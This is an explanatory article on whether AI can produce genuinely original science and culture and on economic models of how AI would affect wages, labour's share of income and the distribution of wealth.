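# Whether AI could automate invention and culture, and what work would remain for people

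## The question and its basic terms

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. For about two centuries, machines have mostly taken over existing tasks, such as threshing grain, welding car bodies or sorting mail, while people have thought up the new products and taken most of the new jobs that came with them. Economists and AI researchers now disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will also take over the work of creating new science, engineering, books, pictures and music, and about what paid work people would have if it did. An answer to one question does not settle the other. AI could write excellent songs while audiences still paid human singers, and AI that never had an original idea could still push down the pay of most people who write for a living.

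The best evidence on where new jobs came from in the past is *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that had appeared since 1940. Its source was an index that Census Bureau staff use to classify the jobs people describe on their forms. When enough people describe a job that fits no entry, the staff add a title. They added "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. A title can appear long after the work begins. The Wright brothers gave their occupation as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, four decades before the index had an entry for airplane designers.

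Saying that "six in ten jobs did not exist in 1940" would slightly overstate this finding. The Census Bureau does not count the workers under each title, so Autor and colleagues had to estimate. If a fifth of an occupation's titles were new, they assigned a fifth of its workers to new work. Many new titles also name a specialty within an old trade. A solar electrician is still an electrician, and restaurants had sommeliers well before 2010.

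The source of the new job titles matters more here than the exact percentage. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. Some patents resembled what an occupation produces, such as a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails. Others resembled the tasks its workers perform, such as a 1976 machine for processing mail. The first kind led to new job titles and more employment, while the second kind led to fewer jobs and no new titles. To check that the link was causal, they used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier. New work therefore came from new products and services that needed human skill, not from automation as such.

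AI could break that pattern at two points, since a machine might both invent the new product and do the new job. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, explained why earlier machines did neither. Factories and power grids created demand for machinists, electricians and telephone operators. Computers later took over much office and factory work, but only work that a programmer could write down as explicit rules. Much skilled judgment is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot spell it out. AI systems can pick up such skills because they learn from examples. Autor still thought the fear of mass job loss misplaced, because low birth rates would leave rich countries short of workers before they ran short of jobs. To the separate worry that AI will make experts redundant, Autor replied that tools generally extend expertise. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond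 Job Displacement*, made that worry one of two scenarios and expected some of both. In the first, machines strip human expertise of its economic value. In the second, people fail to foresee the new forms of expertise, and the problem is getting workers from old jobs to new ones.

### What counts as new

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied useful terms for arguments about machine originality. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to the world. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a sleeve has had a creative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first. Psychologists care most about whether an idea is new to the person who has it. Patent offices and scientific journals look for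 ideas that nobody has had before, and an economy that grows by discovery depends on them.

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, described three ways in which people arrive at new ideas:

- Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system, and Shakespeare pictured sleep as a knitter.
- Exploration moves around inside a style of thinking whose rules already exist. A chemist who identifies one more molecule of a familiar type is exploring, and so is a poet who writes a new sonnet.
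- Transformation changes one of the rules, so that people can think what the old style ruled out. Chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a new field of chemistry. In painting, Picasso and Georges Braque dropped the rule that a picture shows its subject from a single viewpoint, and the result was Cubism.

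The border between exploring and transforming is blurred. As Boden acknowledged, any change of rule, however small, permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was deep enough to count as transforming. Disputes over whether an AI system has ever had a transformative idea can therefore be as much about how to classify the idea as about the facts. Boden also thought that the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, even when the results are new to the world, and she included most of the working lives of Mozart and of Crick and Watson. If that is right, a machine that could only explore could still do most of what inventors and artists do for pay.

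Machines did a little of this long before current AI. In the early 1980s a program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent. In 2009 Boden considered combination the hardest of the three for a computer, because no program knew as much about the world as an ordinary adult. Language models, which learn from a large part of everything people have written, have removed much of that obstacle. Another difficulty, described in the 2004 essay, has diminished less. A program can easily produce endless variations, but it is hard to state what makes one of them good clearly enough for the program to choose.

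### Tasks, weak links and the production of ideas

Economists mostly analyse automation with a task model, which treats production as many separate tasks and assumes that firms give each one to people or machines, whichever costs less. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and sorts 600 letters an hour, or 5 cents a letter. A sorting machine rents for $90 an hour and handles 1,500 letters, or 6 cents each, so the clerk keeps the task. When the machine reaches 1,800 letters an hour, the costs are equal, and beyond that the firm switches. Jones and Tonetti (2026) pointed out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the switch itself saves nothing, because it happens where the costs are equal. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving much faster than the clerk would have.

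The clerk then needs other work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises the usual terms, which are displacement, when machines take tasks from people, and reinstatement, when new tasks appear that people do better. Average wages depend on which happens faster. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves no room for reinstatement, because it holds the list of tasks fixed and treats a new technology as a new way to do an old task. A satellite-guided tractor, for example, is one more way to till soil. This keeps the model simple, but nothing in it corresponds directly to the new job titles in the census index.

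How much a cheap task adds to total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below one, every task is essential. Take a firm with two tasks, design and building, and an elasticity of one half. Its output is then

1 / (1/D + 1/B)

where D and B are the amounts of design and building. If both equal 2, output is 1. Now let AI make design unlimited. The term 1/D shrinks to zero and output rises to 2, where it stops, because the firm can still do only so much building. With an elasticity of two, unlimited design would mean unlimited output. An essential task that holds back the total in this way, however plentiful the other tasks become, is a weak link. Timothy Taylor, an economics editor, gave a larger example in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Software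 accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If all of it became free, people would be better off, but nowhere near infinitely so.

Research fits the same framework. Economists treat it as production, with scientists, instruments and computers as inputs and ideas as the output. Jones and Tonetti include an "idea production function" of this kind in their model. A drug laboratory, for example, uses chemists and equipment to produce the knowledge that a certain compound works. Since research consists of tasks, machines can take over some and leave others. Better instruments automated parts of scientific work throughout the past 150 years, and average US income per person still grew at about 2% a year, according to an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, as reported in Taylor's post in Conversable Economist. More recently, the AI system AlphaFold took over the prediction of protein shapes.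 Charles Jones (2026) observed in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Automating research, unlike automating letter-sorting, can lead to further automation, because new ideas improve the machines and better machines can take over more of the research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. As long as people remain an essential input, the number of researchers limits how fast ideas arrive. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyzes the case in which AI can do all the essential scientific work. In that case, the growth of compute, the computing capacity available to run AI, sets the pace of discovery.

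### Why pay can rise while labour's share falls

The labour share is the part of an economy's total income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital such as machines, land and companies. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so pay can rise even while the labour share falls. Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million a year and receive 60% of it, so that average pay is $60,000. New machines then double output with the same staff, and the labour share drops to 40%. Average pay rises to $80,000. It would fall below $60,000 only if the labour share fell below 30%.

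Recent American figures show the same combination on a smaller scale. The labour share in US business outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0% and output per hour rose 2.1%.

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) went further and estimated that the fall in labour's share of income itself accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because handing tasks to machines raised output by more than it cut labour's share. The estimate is rough, since their statistical fit explains less than a quarter of the variation in the US data. They also assume competitive markets. If labour's share falls because powerful firms keep more of the proceeds, they would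 expect wages to fall too. Some workers can also lose while the average wage rises, and people who own little capital miss out on the part of income that is growing.

Machines lower the average wage if they replace workers easily enough. The model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) puts that threshold above the range of existing estimates of how easily AI and labour replace each other. But an AI that could do nearly everything a person does might be a much closer substitute than the technologies economists have been able to measure.

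### Where AI stands, and four views of what follows

As of December 2026, AI systems write software, prose and research reports, and make images, music and video. As agents, they carry out long tasks with little supervision, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Charles Jones (2026) noted in May, in slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had outscored every human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Anthropic has since released stronger models. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, and it has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI models can also control robots, but much less dependably than they write code.

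Opinions about where this leads fall roughly into four groups. Some expect the original ideas that change the rules to keep coming from people, because AI reworks what people have already made. Restrepo expects that once AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute, average wages will stay above their earlier level while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect the tasks that machines cannot yet do to be weak links that slow the gains from AI and keep the people who do those tasks valuable for decades. Others expect that as machine-made goods become cheap, people will spend more on things they value partly because a person provides them, such as a concert or a teacher's attention.

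## The view that originality stays human

People who hold this view accept that AI systems write new sentences and make new pictures. They argue that a language model can restate and combine what people have already written, but that producing new knowledge requires experimenting on the world and being willing to believe something that existing writing contradicts.

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the business-school professors Felin and Holweg (2024) used heavier-than-air flight as their main case to show what going further involves. An informed person in 1900 had good reasons to think that nobody would ever fly. The geologist Joseph LeConte had argued in 1888 that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and that the largest fliers, such as turkeys and bustards, struggled to take off. The astronomer Simon Newcomb added that even the condor weighed much less than a man. The physicist Lord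 Kelvin had "not the slightest molecule of faith in aerial navigation". Experience was discouraging too. The German aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896. When Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience in 1903, the *New York Times* estimated that success was one to ten million years away, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

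### Imitation and innovation

The Berkeley psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, classed language models with writing, print and libraries, as technologies for passing on what people already know. They argued that cultures progress because people copy one another, which saves them from rediscovering everything, and because some people discover things nobody could have told them. Good copying is faithful to its source, whether or not the source is right, while discovery requires checking ideas against the world. Training a model to predict the next word rewards faithful copying but doesn't check sentences against what they describe.

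Copying can still produce something new. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Yiu and colleagues call this interpolation, because it stays within what people already know. They reserve "innovation" for extrapolation, which goes beyond known cases. A perfect imitator trained on the scientific writing of 1900 could have written a fluent new article on why the condor marks the upper limit of flight.

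They tested the distinction with everyday objects. In one problem, participants had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People tend to keep a ruler with a compass, but a teapot has a round base to trace. Separately, they asked which object went best with the compass. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models.

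| | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

In another experiment, children used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are on it. Sometimes one block was enough, and sometimes it took a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks, but language models given the children's observations as text did not. Two systems that learn by trial and error also struggled, despite far more training than the children had.

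These results are old for AI, and even in 2023 the tool test was weak evidence of a permanent limit, because GPT-4 scored within nine points of the children. Rerunning the experiments on newer models would not be simple, since some of the 2023 models cited the team's own published blicket papers in their answers. The argument about training is stronger than the evidence from the scores, and it applies to any system to the extent that the system learns by copying.

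### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

Felin and Holweg start from the usual account of rational belief, in which people should believe a claim as strongly as the evidence supports it. A model trained on text does something similar, but with the claim's frequency in place of evidence. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written up to then. Texts that followed Aristotle and Ptolemy would far outnumber those that followed Copernicus, so the model's output would contradict Galileo. It would have no way to tell that Galileo's unpopular belief was right and Tycho Brahe's popular astrology was wrong.

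People can hold a belief that the evidence does not yet support. Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry and think new knowledge depends on it, because belief makes people act and directs their attention. Wilbur Wright wrote in a letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible", and he expected to lose money and perhaps his life over it. LeConte and the Wrights all studied birds, but LeConte looked at their weight while the Wrights watched how they positioned their wings in a turn. The Wrights also read the reports of failed flights to learn why each had failed.

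They then split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. For lift, they built a wind tunnel, varied the shape and angle of small wings, and measured the results. They concluded that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift. They could not have found the new figures by reading, because nobody had made the measurements. Here, going beyond the data meant producing more of it, in a direction the existing data gave little reason to try.

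Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the 1633 example with hindsight. Many people have held beliefs against the evidence and been wrong, and it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs will turn out to be right. They also assume that a model can only report the majority opinion, but a user could ask the same model for the best case against Ptolemy. Their claim that a language model cannot solve new problems is contradicted by AI's recent proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades. In a footnote, they allow that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they call human.

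### The excellent student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, reached a similar view from experience. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Wolf recalled being a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, and then a mediocre researcher who found it hard to doubt anything learned in class. Wolf thinks AI companies are building models that resemble that student. The hardest tests for these models consist of questions with known answers, whereas a breakthrough often starts with a question nobody had thought to ask. For example, biologists had known CRISPR for decades as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes.

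Wolf wrote the essay in reply to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of discovery into five to ten years. Wolf expected current trends to lead to "a country of yes-men on servers". LeConte fits the description quite well, because he gave a well-supported answer to the wrong question, which was how heavy a flying animal can be.

Wolf also said in advance what would not change his mind. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go, helped by a move, number 37, that astonished experts. Wolf considered this a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and said the equivalent of a scientific revolution would be to invent a game as good as Go. He expected AI to produce an unusually elegant proof soon and did not count that either, but he would count a link between unrelated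 fields that opened a new area of mathematics. AI's solutions to famous problems therefore do not by themselves refute Wolf, since people posed the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that Wolf applies the same reasoning to art, where people want the most interesting work and a model tends towards the most likely one.

Some researchers at the leading AI companies share the doubt. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind describes the missing step as abduction, which means proposing a new hypothesis to explain what people observe. He grants that AI has mastered induction, or finding patterns in data, and is quickly mastering deduction, as in formal proof. His example of abduction is Einstein's general theory of relativity, for which there were few observations to find a pattern in.

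### Invention as recombination

One reply is that people do not originate in this strong sense either, because their new ideas are combinations of old ones. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of growth on this premise in 1998, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) extended it to AI. Weitzman compared ideas to plants that breeders cross to get new varieties, which they can then cross again. Edison, for example, got the idea of a domestic lighting network by combining the electric lamp with the system that already piped gas into homes. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Because the possibilities multiply much faster than the ideas, the scarce resource is the capacity to pick out and develop the good combinations.

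The Wrights' aeroplane looks much less like a leap when seen as a recombination of existing ideas. They asked the Smithsonian Institution for records of previous attempts and studied Lilienthal, Octave Chanute and George Cayley. Cayley had treated lift, propulsion and control as separate problems about a century earlier. They drove their propellers with bicycle-style chains. Their own contributions included the decision to persist and the wind-tunnel measurements, and of these only the measurements clearly go beyond recombination.

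If invention is mostly recombination, an AI trained on nearly everything written should be good at it. Bazzichi and colleagues modeled whether firms would use AI that way. Firms in the model choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but success brings a bigger advance and a more valuable monopoly. AI does a given share of the research tasks and helps most with distant combinations. It also helps competitors, who replace each invention sooner and so reduce the reward for a risky project. Under some conditions, firms combine more distant ideas as AI's share of the tasks grows, but closer ones once that share passes a threshold, even though AI could do bolder work.

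This is theory, and the evidence Bazzichi and colleagues cite on the direction of research is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2 led to more basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures.

There is also direct evidence that text-trained models can produce true statements absent from their training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA with specified effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the models' training text ended. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training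 data appeared just once. This is because many one-off facts in a sample suggest that many others remain unseen, so a well-calibrated model assigns more probability to statements absent from its training data.

Some of those statements are true and others are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues calculated that if each plausible candidate has a probability p of being true, the model produces p / (1 − p) discoveries for every plausible falsehood. When p is one half, that is one discovery per falsehood, and when p is one in ten, it is one for every nine. This result partly answers the 1633 example, because a model need not stick to what its texts repeat most often. It also quantifies the problem of telling Galileo from Brahe, which people face too. But the researchers chose the targets, so in Boden's terms the models were exploring.

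### Learning from results

Another reply accepts most of the criticism of imitation but denies that AI has to learn by imitation. Silver and Sutton (2025) are pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they agree that human data cannot contain breakthroughs nobody has made, and that a system without contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They point out that an AI trained on the thinking of a thousand years ago might have reasoned about physics in religious terms.

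They propose letting systems act and rewarding them according to what happens. If human experts score an AI's proposals in advance, the AI cannot learn a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. Rewards based on measured results, such as the strength of a material or a patient's resting heart rate, avoid this limit. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more while a proof checker tested its work. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

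A wind tunnel provides the same kind of signal. A system connected to one could try thousands of wings, keep those with the most lift and end up with shapes that appear in no book. Silver and Sutton seem clearly right about this, and the limits of next-word prediction do not apply to such a system. The harder step is deciding to build the tunnel. Somebody had to suspect that the published lift figures were wrong and that lift, unlike the weight of birds, was worth measuring. Felin and Holweg rank posing a problem above solving one. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded on closed problems with precisely defined rewards but did not extend to open-ended ones. They predict that agents acting in the real world over long periods will close that gap. It is also harder to see what the reward would be for a novel, because no instrument measures whether a book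 is interesting.

### What would count against each side

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Wolf suggested a similar test using a recent discovery that the model could not know about. If a model passed such a test without leading hints, it would be very hard to argue that systems trained on human work only rearrange it.

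A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with part of Zahavy's jump already made. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. A 1904 cutoff would be a much harder test.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a 1913 cutoff, and Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion. They are far smaller than the leading models, and there is much less digitised text from before their cutoff dates to train them on. If one of them failed to find general relativity, the most likely reason would be that the model was weak.

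A version about flight would separate the arguments better. Developers could train a capable model on text from before 1903 and ask it how a person might fly. If it could only repeat LeConte, that would support Felin and Holweg. If it proposed measuring lift and explained why, they would be wrong about what a model can learn from text. Giving the model a simulated wind tunnel would test Silver and Sutton's claim. The strongest evidence against that claim would be a long run of agents with laboratories and clear rewards that kept improving on problems people had set but never posed one that scientists thought worth taking up.

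The recombination argument is the hardest to test, because a historian can describe almost any invention afterwards as a combination of earlier ones. Wolf's standard is also hard to test, because paradigm shifts are rare. He estimates that all of world science produces one or two a year, so a few years without one from AI would be weak evidence that AI cannot produce them.

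## The view that labour's share of income falls to zero

Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero even though people keep working for wages. He argues that once AI can do every kind of valuable work, nearly all growth comes from compute.

### Work that must grow and work that need not

Restrepo defines AGI as technology that can do every kind of human work with some finite amount of compute, including physical work, since computers can control machines. The amount may be so large that a job could be automated but isn't worth automating. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit, and that competitive markets pay people and compute what each adds to output.

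Restrepo then divides work by what happens when its quantity stops growing. Bottleneck work has to expand with the economy, or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, keeping order and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same quantity while everything else grows, without its price rising indefinitely. Here he suggests arts and crafts, literature, design, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, which people would value but whose smaller supply they would not treat as a crisis. He offers these lists only as illustrations, because the dividing line depends on what people want in the future. If his guesses are right, science must eventually be automated, but much of culture need not be.

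The automation of bottleneck work follows almost directly from its definition. Suppose only people produced energy and compute did everything else. Because the number of people is limited, the energy supply would stay roughly fixed as the rest of the economy grew, and the price of energy would rise without limit. Eventually that price would exceed the cost of producing energy with compute, and firms would switch. The same argument applies to science. Supplementary work can remain unautomated because its price never rises that far.

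Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, people and compute can each produce without the other, and output becomes the sum of what each contributes. To see why, return to the earlier example of design and building, where output is 1 / (1/D + 1/B). Suppose an economy has two people and 100 units of compute, and produces only houses. Replacing one person's design work takes 1 unit of compute, and replacing one person's building work takes 4.

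| Stage | Houses | Pay per person, in houses | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Compute designs, people build | 1.96 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Compute can also build | 12 | 0.44 | 7% |
| The same, with 1,000 units of compute | 112 | 0.44 | 0.8% |

When compute can also build, each of the two builders saves 4 units of compute, so the economy produces as much as it would with 108 units of compute and no people. With the best split between design and building, a house takes 9 units, so the economy produces 12 houses. Each builder earns what 4 units of compute would produce, which is four ninths of a house. Ten times as much compute multiplies output by more than nine but doesn't change the builders' pay.

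Restrepo proved that any economy meeting his assumptions ends up this way if all its work is bottleneck work. Output becomes

A × (Q + H)

where Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People who do bottleneck work earn exactly the value of the compute they save.

The model adds a separate term for supplementary work, the jobs that stay human, and those jobs pay less than the compute needed to replace the worker would cost. If a novelist earned more than that, automating the novels would be cheaper. Restrepo argues that such work stays human because so many people are available to do it that their pay is too low to justify using scarce compute. A potter or a novelist could therefore keep a trade that AI could do, but would not share in the economy's growth.

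### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, because the resources it uses to make one good are not available to make another. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary is still better off hiring one and using the time for surgery. By the same reasoning, people could still sell their work to an AI that was better than them at every task, as long as its compute had other uses.

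Restrepo accepts this, and it is why the builders' pay in the example does not drop to zero. But Ricardo's principle is about gains from trade and does not guarantee either side a fixed share of the combined income. When one trading partner is big enough, it makes both goods itself, and its costs set the price. In the example with 100 units, compute does 16 of the 18 units of building, so the two human builders cannot charge more than it would cost to have compute do their work. Similarly, a small island trading with a continent that doubles in size every few years gains from the trade, but its share of the joint income keeps shrinking.

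Restrepo also argues that total pay cannot be lower than before AGI. Some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as people did before. If the market paid them less than they could make there, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently. He notes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for land, energy or other scarce resources.

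The comparison is with an economy that has no compute or automation. In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) questioned whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. The example supports their doubt. Pay ends above the 0.25 people earned on their own, but at less than half of the 0.96 they earned when building was the only task compute could not do.

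Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for this. If automation is limited by scarce compute, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms must wait for AI to learn each task, wages move in jumps. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn a premium, which they lose suddenly when AI learns the last of those tasks.

### How small the share could get

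Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second (flops), and that all the world's computers together have a capacity of about 10^21. Taking the low figure for the brain, 8 billion people amount to 8 × 10^25 flops. If total compute reached 10^28, labour's share of income could be at most

8 × 10^25 / (10^28 + 8 × 10^25)

or about 0.8%. Restrepo doesn't name the 10^28 figure, which is ten million times current capacity. Capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace it would take roughly four more decades to get there.

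The ceiling on labour's share depends heavily on the figure used for the brain. At 10^18 flops each, people together amount to 8 × 10^27 flops and the ceiling is about 44%, not very far below the 53% that American workers outside farming received in late 2026. Brain speed is also only a stand-in for what matters in the model, the compute an AI would need to do the most demanding work a person can do. Nobody knows whether that is more or less than a brain uses. Restrepo's argument supports an eventual fall towards zero much more strongly than it supports any particular date. He cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 flops, which would make either figure for the brain negligible.

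He also concludes that people's work would matter little to the economy. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy output would barely change, which is why he titled the paper "We Won't be Missed".

### When compute does the science

In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets compute do scientific work, which raises the productivity of everything else. He assumes that ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. Once compute can do every essential part of research, the long-run pace of discovery depends on growth in compute rather than population growth, and human scientists contribute only as much as a little extra compute would.

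In Restrepo's model, if compute grows at a rate g, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, technology grows at g/β and output at g + g/β. With compute growing 20% a year and β equal to 2, technology would advance 10% a year and output would grow 30%. Progress would be very fast by historical standards, but steady. Output would not explode to infinity, because that would require an explosion in compute.

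Automated science would also keep wages from stagnating. In Restrepo's equation, better technology raises the value of both compute and human work, so pay would grow 10% a year in this example. Labour's share would still fall towards zero because output would grow three times as fast.

Restrepo's model produces no explosion partly because it takes the growth of compute as given, so better science cannot speed it up. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let output feed back into investment in machines. Once machines do enough of both production and research, each speeds up the other, and output becomes infinite in finite time. Wages also rise sharply. Korinek and Suh do not take the infinity literally, and expect scarce resources to slow growth eventually. In both models, AI could keep science going with few people, but the speed differs because the models treat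 the supply of machines differently.

### Wages that rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of numbers takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a lot. As computing improves, machines take over tasks that need more compute. This crowds workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers pay. Investment in machines raises pay, because the remaining human tasks become worth more when there are more machines to work with. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or investment is faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, all starting with labour receiving 66% of income.

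| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise nearly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail slowly | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

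In both AGI scenarios the collapse comes while there are still tasks only people can do. Once those tasks are too few to occupy everyone, some people have to do work that machines can also do. Because the workers in the model are identical, everybody's pay then falls to what a machine earns its owner. In one illustration with plentiful machines, wages climb until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. Autor and Kausik also found that wages first rise and then fall as labour's share shrinks, and they estimated that the United States and eleven other industrial countries are all still on the rising side.

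In Korinek and Suh's main model, the wage under full automation equals what people would earn if machines did no tasks. That fits Restrepo's claim that pay does not fall below its level before any automation. But with the model's starting values, workers begin the simulation earning about 2.8 times that wage, so they lose nearly two thirds of their pay.

Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. Wages can recover after the collapse if machines do the research that improves technology. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages do worse. When that resource accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh think both effects are real but did not combine them.

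They also considered what happens if society keeps some jobs for people after machines can do them, as it might with priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. A government could get a similar effect by holding back automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would start doing so around year 14 and wages would keep rising. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output it could have had.

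### Who would own the wealth

If labour's share is close to zero, people's income depends on what they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and get better returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think this was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. If machines needed no workers, accumulating capital would no longer have this effect.

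Current levels of inequality suggest where this would start. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

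Income inequality would therefore rise to at least the level of wealth inequality, and Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher. Less wealthy people mostly own houses, which contribute little to an automated economy. The fastest-growing AI companies tend to be private, so ordinary savers cannot invest in them, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The gap would keep widening, since even small differences in saving or returns compound. Eventually, nearly everything would belong to the heirs of whoever was richest at the transition and saved the most. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to have underused workers use imported equipment.

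They propose a worldwide progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They admit that it would be hard to enforce, because robot factories could be located anywhere. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects to both the forecast and the remedy. He accepts that AI could push capital's share of income to 70% or 80%, but sees 100% as a special case. To reach it, either machines must be able to replace people perfectly in everything, or capital must grow without limit. Capital grows without limit only if another machine is always worth buying, however many there already are, so its return must always cover its loss of value plus whatever savers require for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder, because new AI hardware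 makes last year's obsolete. Albrecht thinks such hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year. If savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% forever.

That is a high bar, but it does not rule out Korinek and Suh's result. In their simulations a machine yields 50% a year before depreciation, no matter how many machines there are. Raising annual depreciation from their 10% to Albrecht's 30%, and setting savers' required return at 3%, cuts long-run growth from 18% to about 8.5%, but labour's share still goes to zero. The main dispute is over the 50% yield, which Korinek and Suh assumed, and whether shortages of energy, land or minerals would eventually lower it. Albrecht's argument weakens the claim that labour's share must reach zero more than the claim that it would fall a long way.

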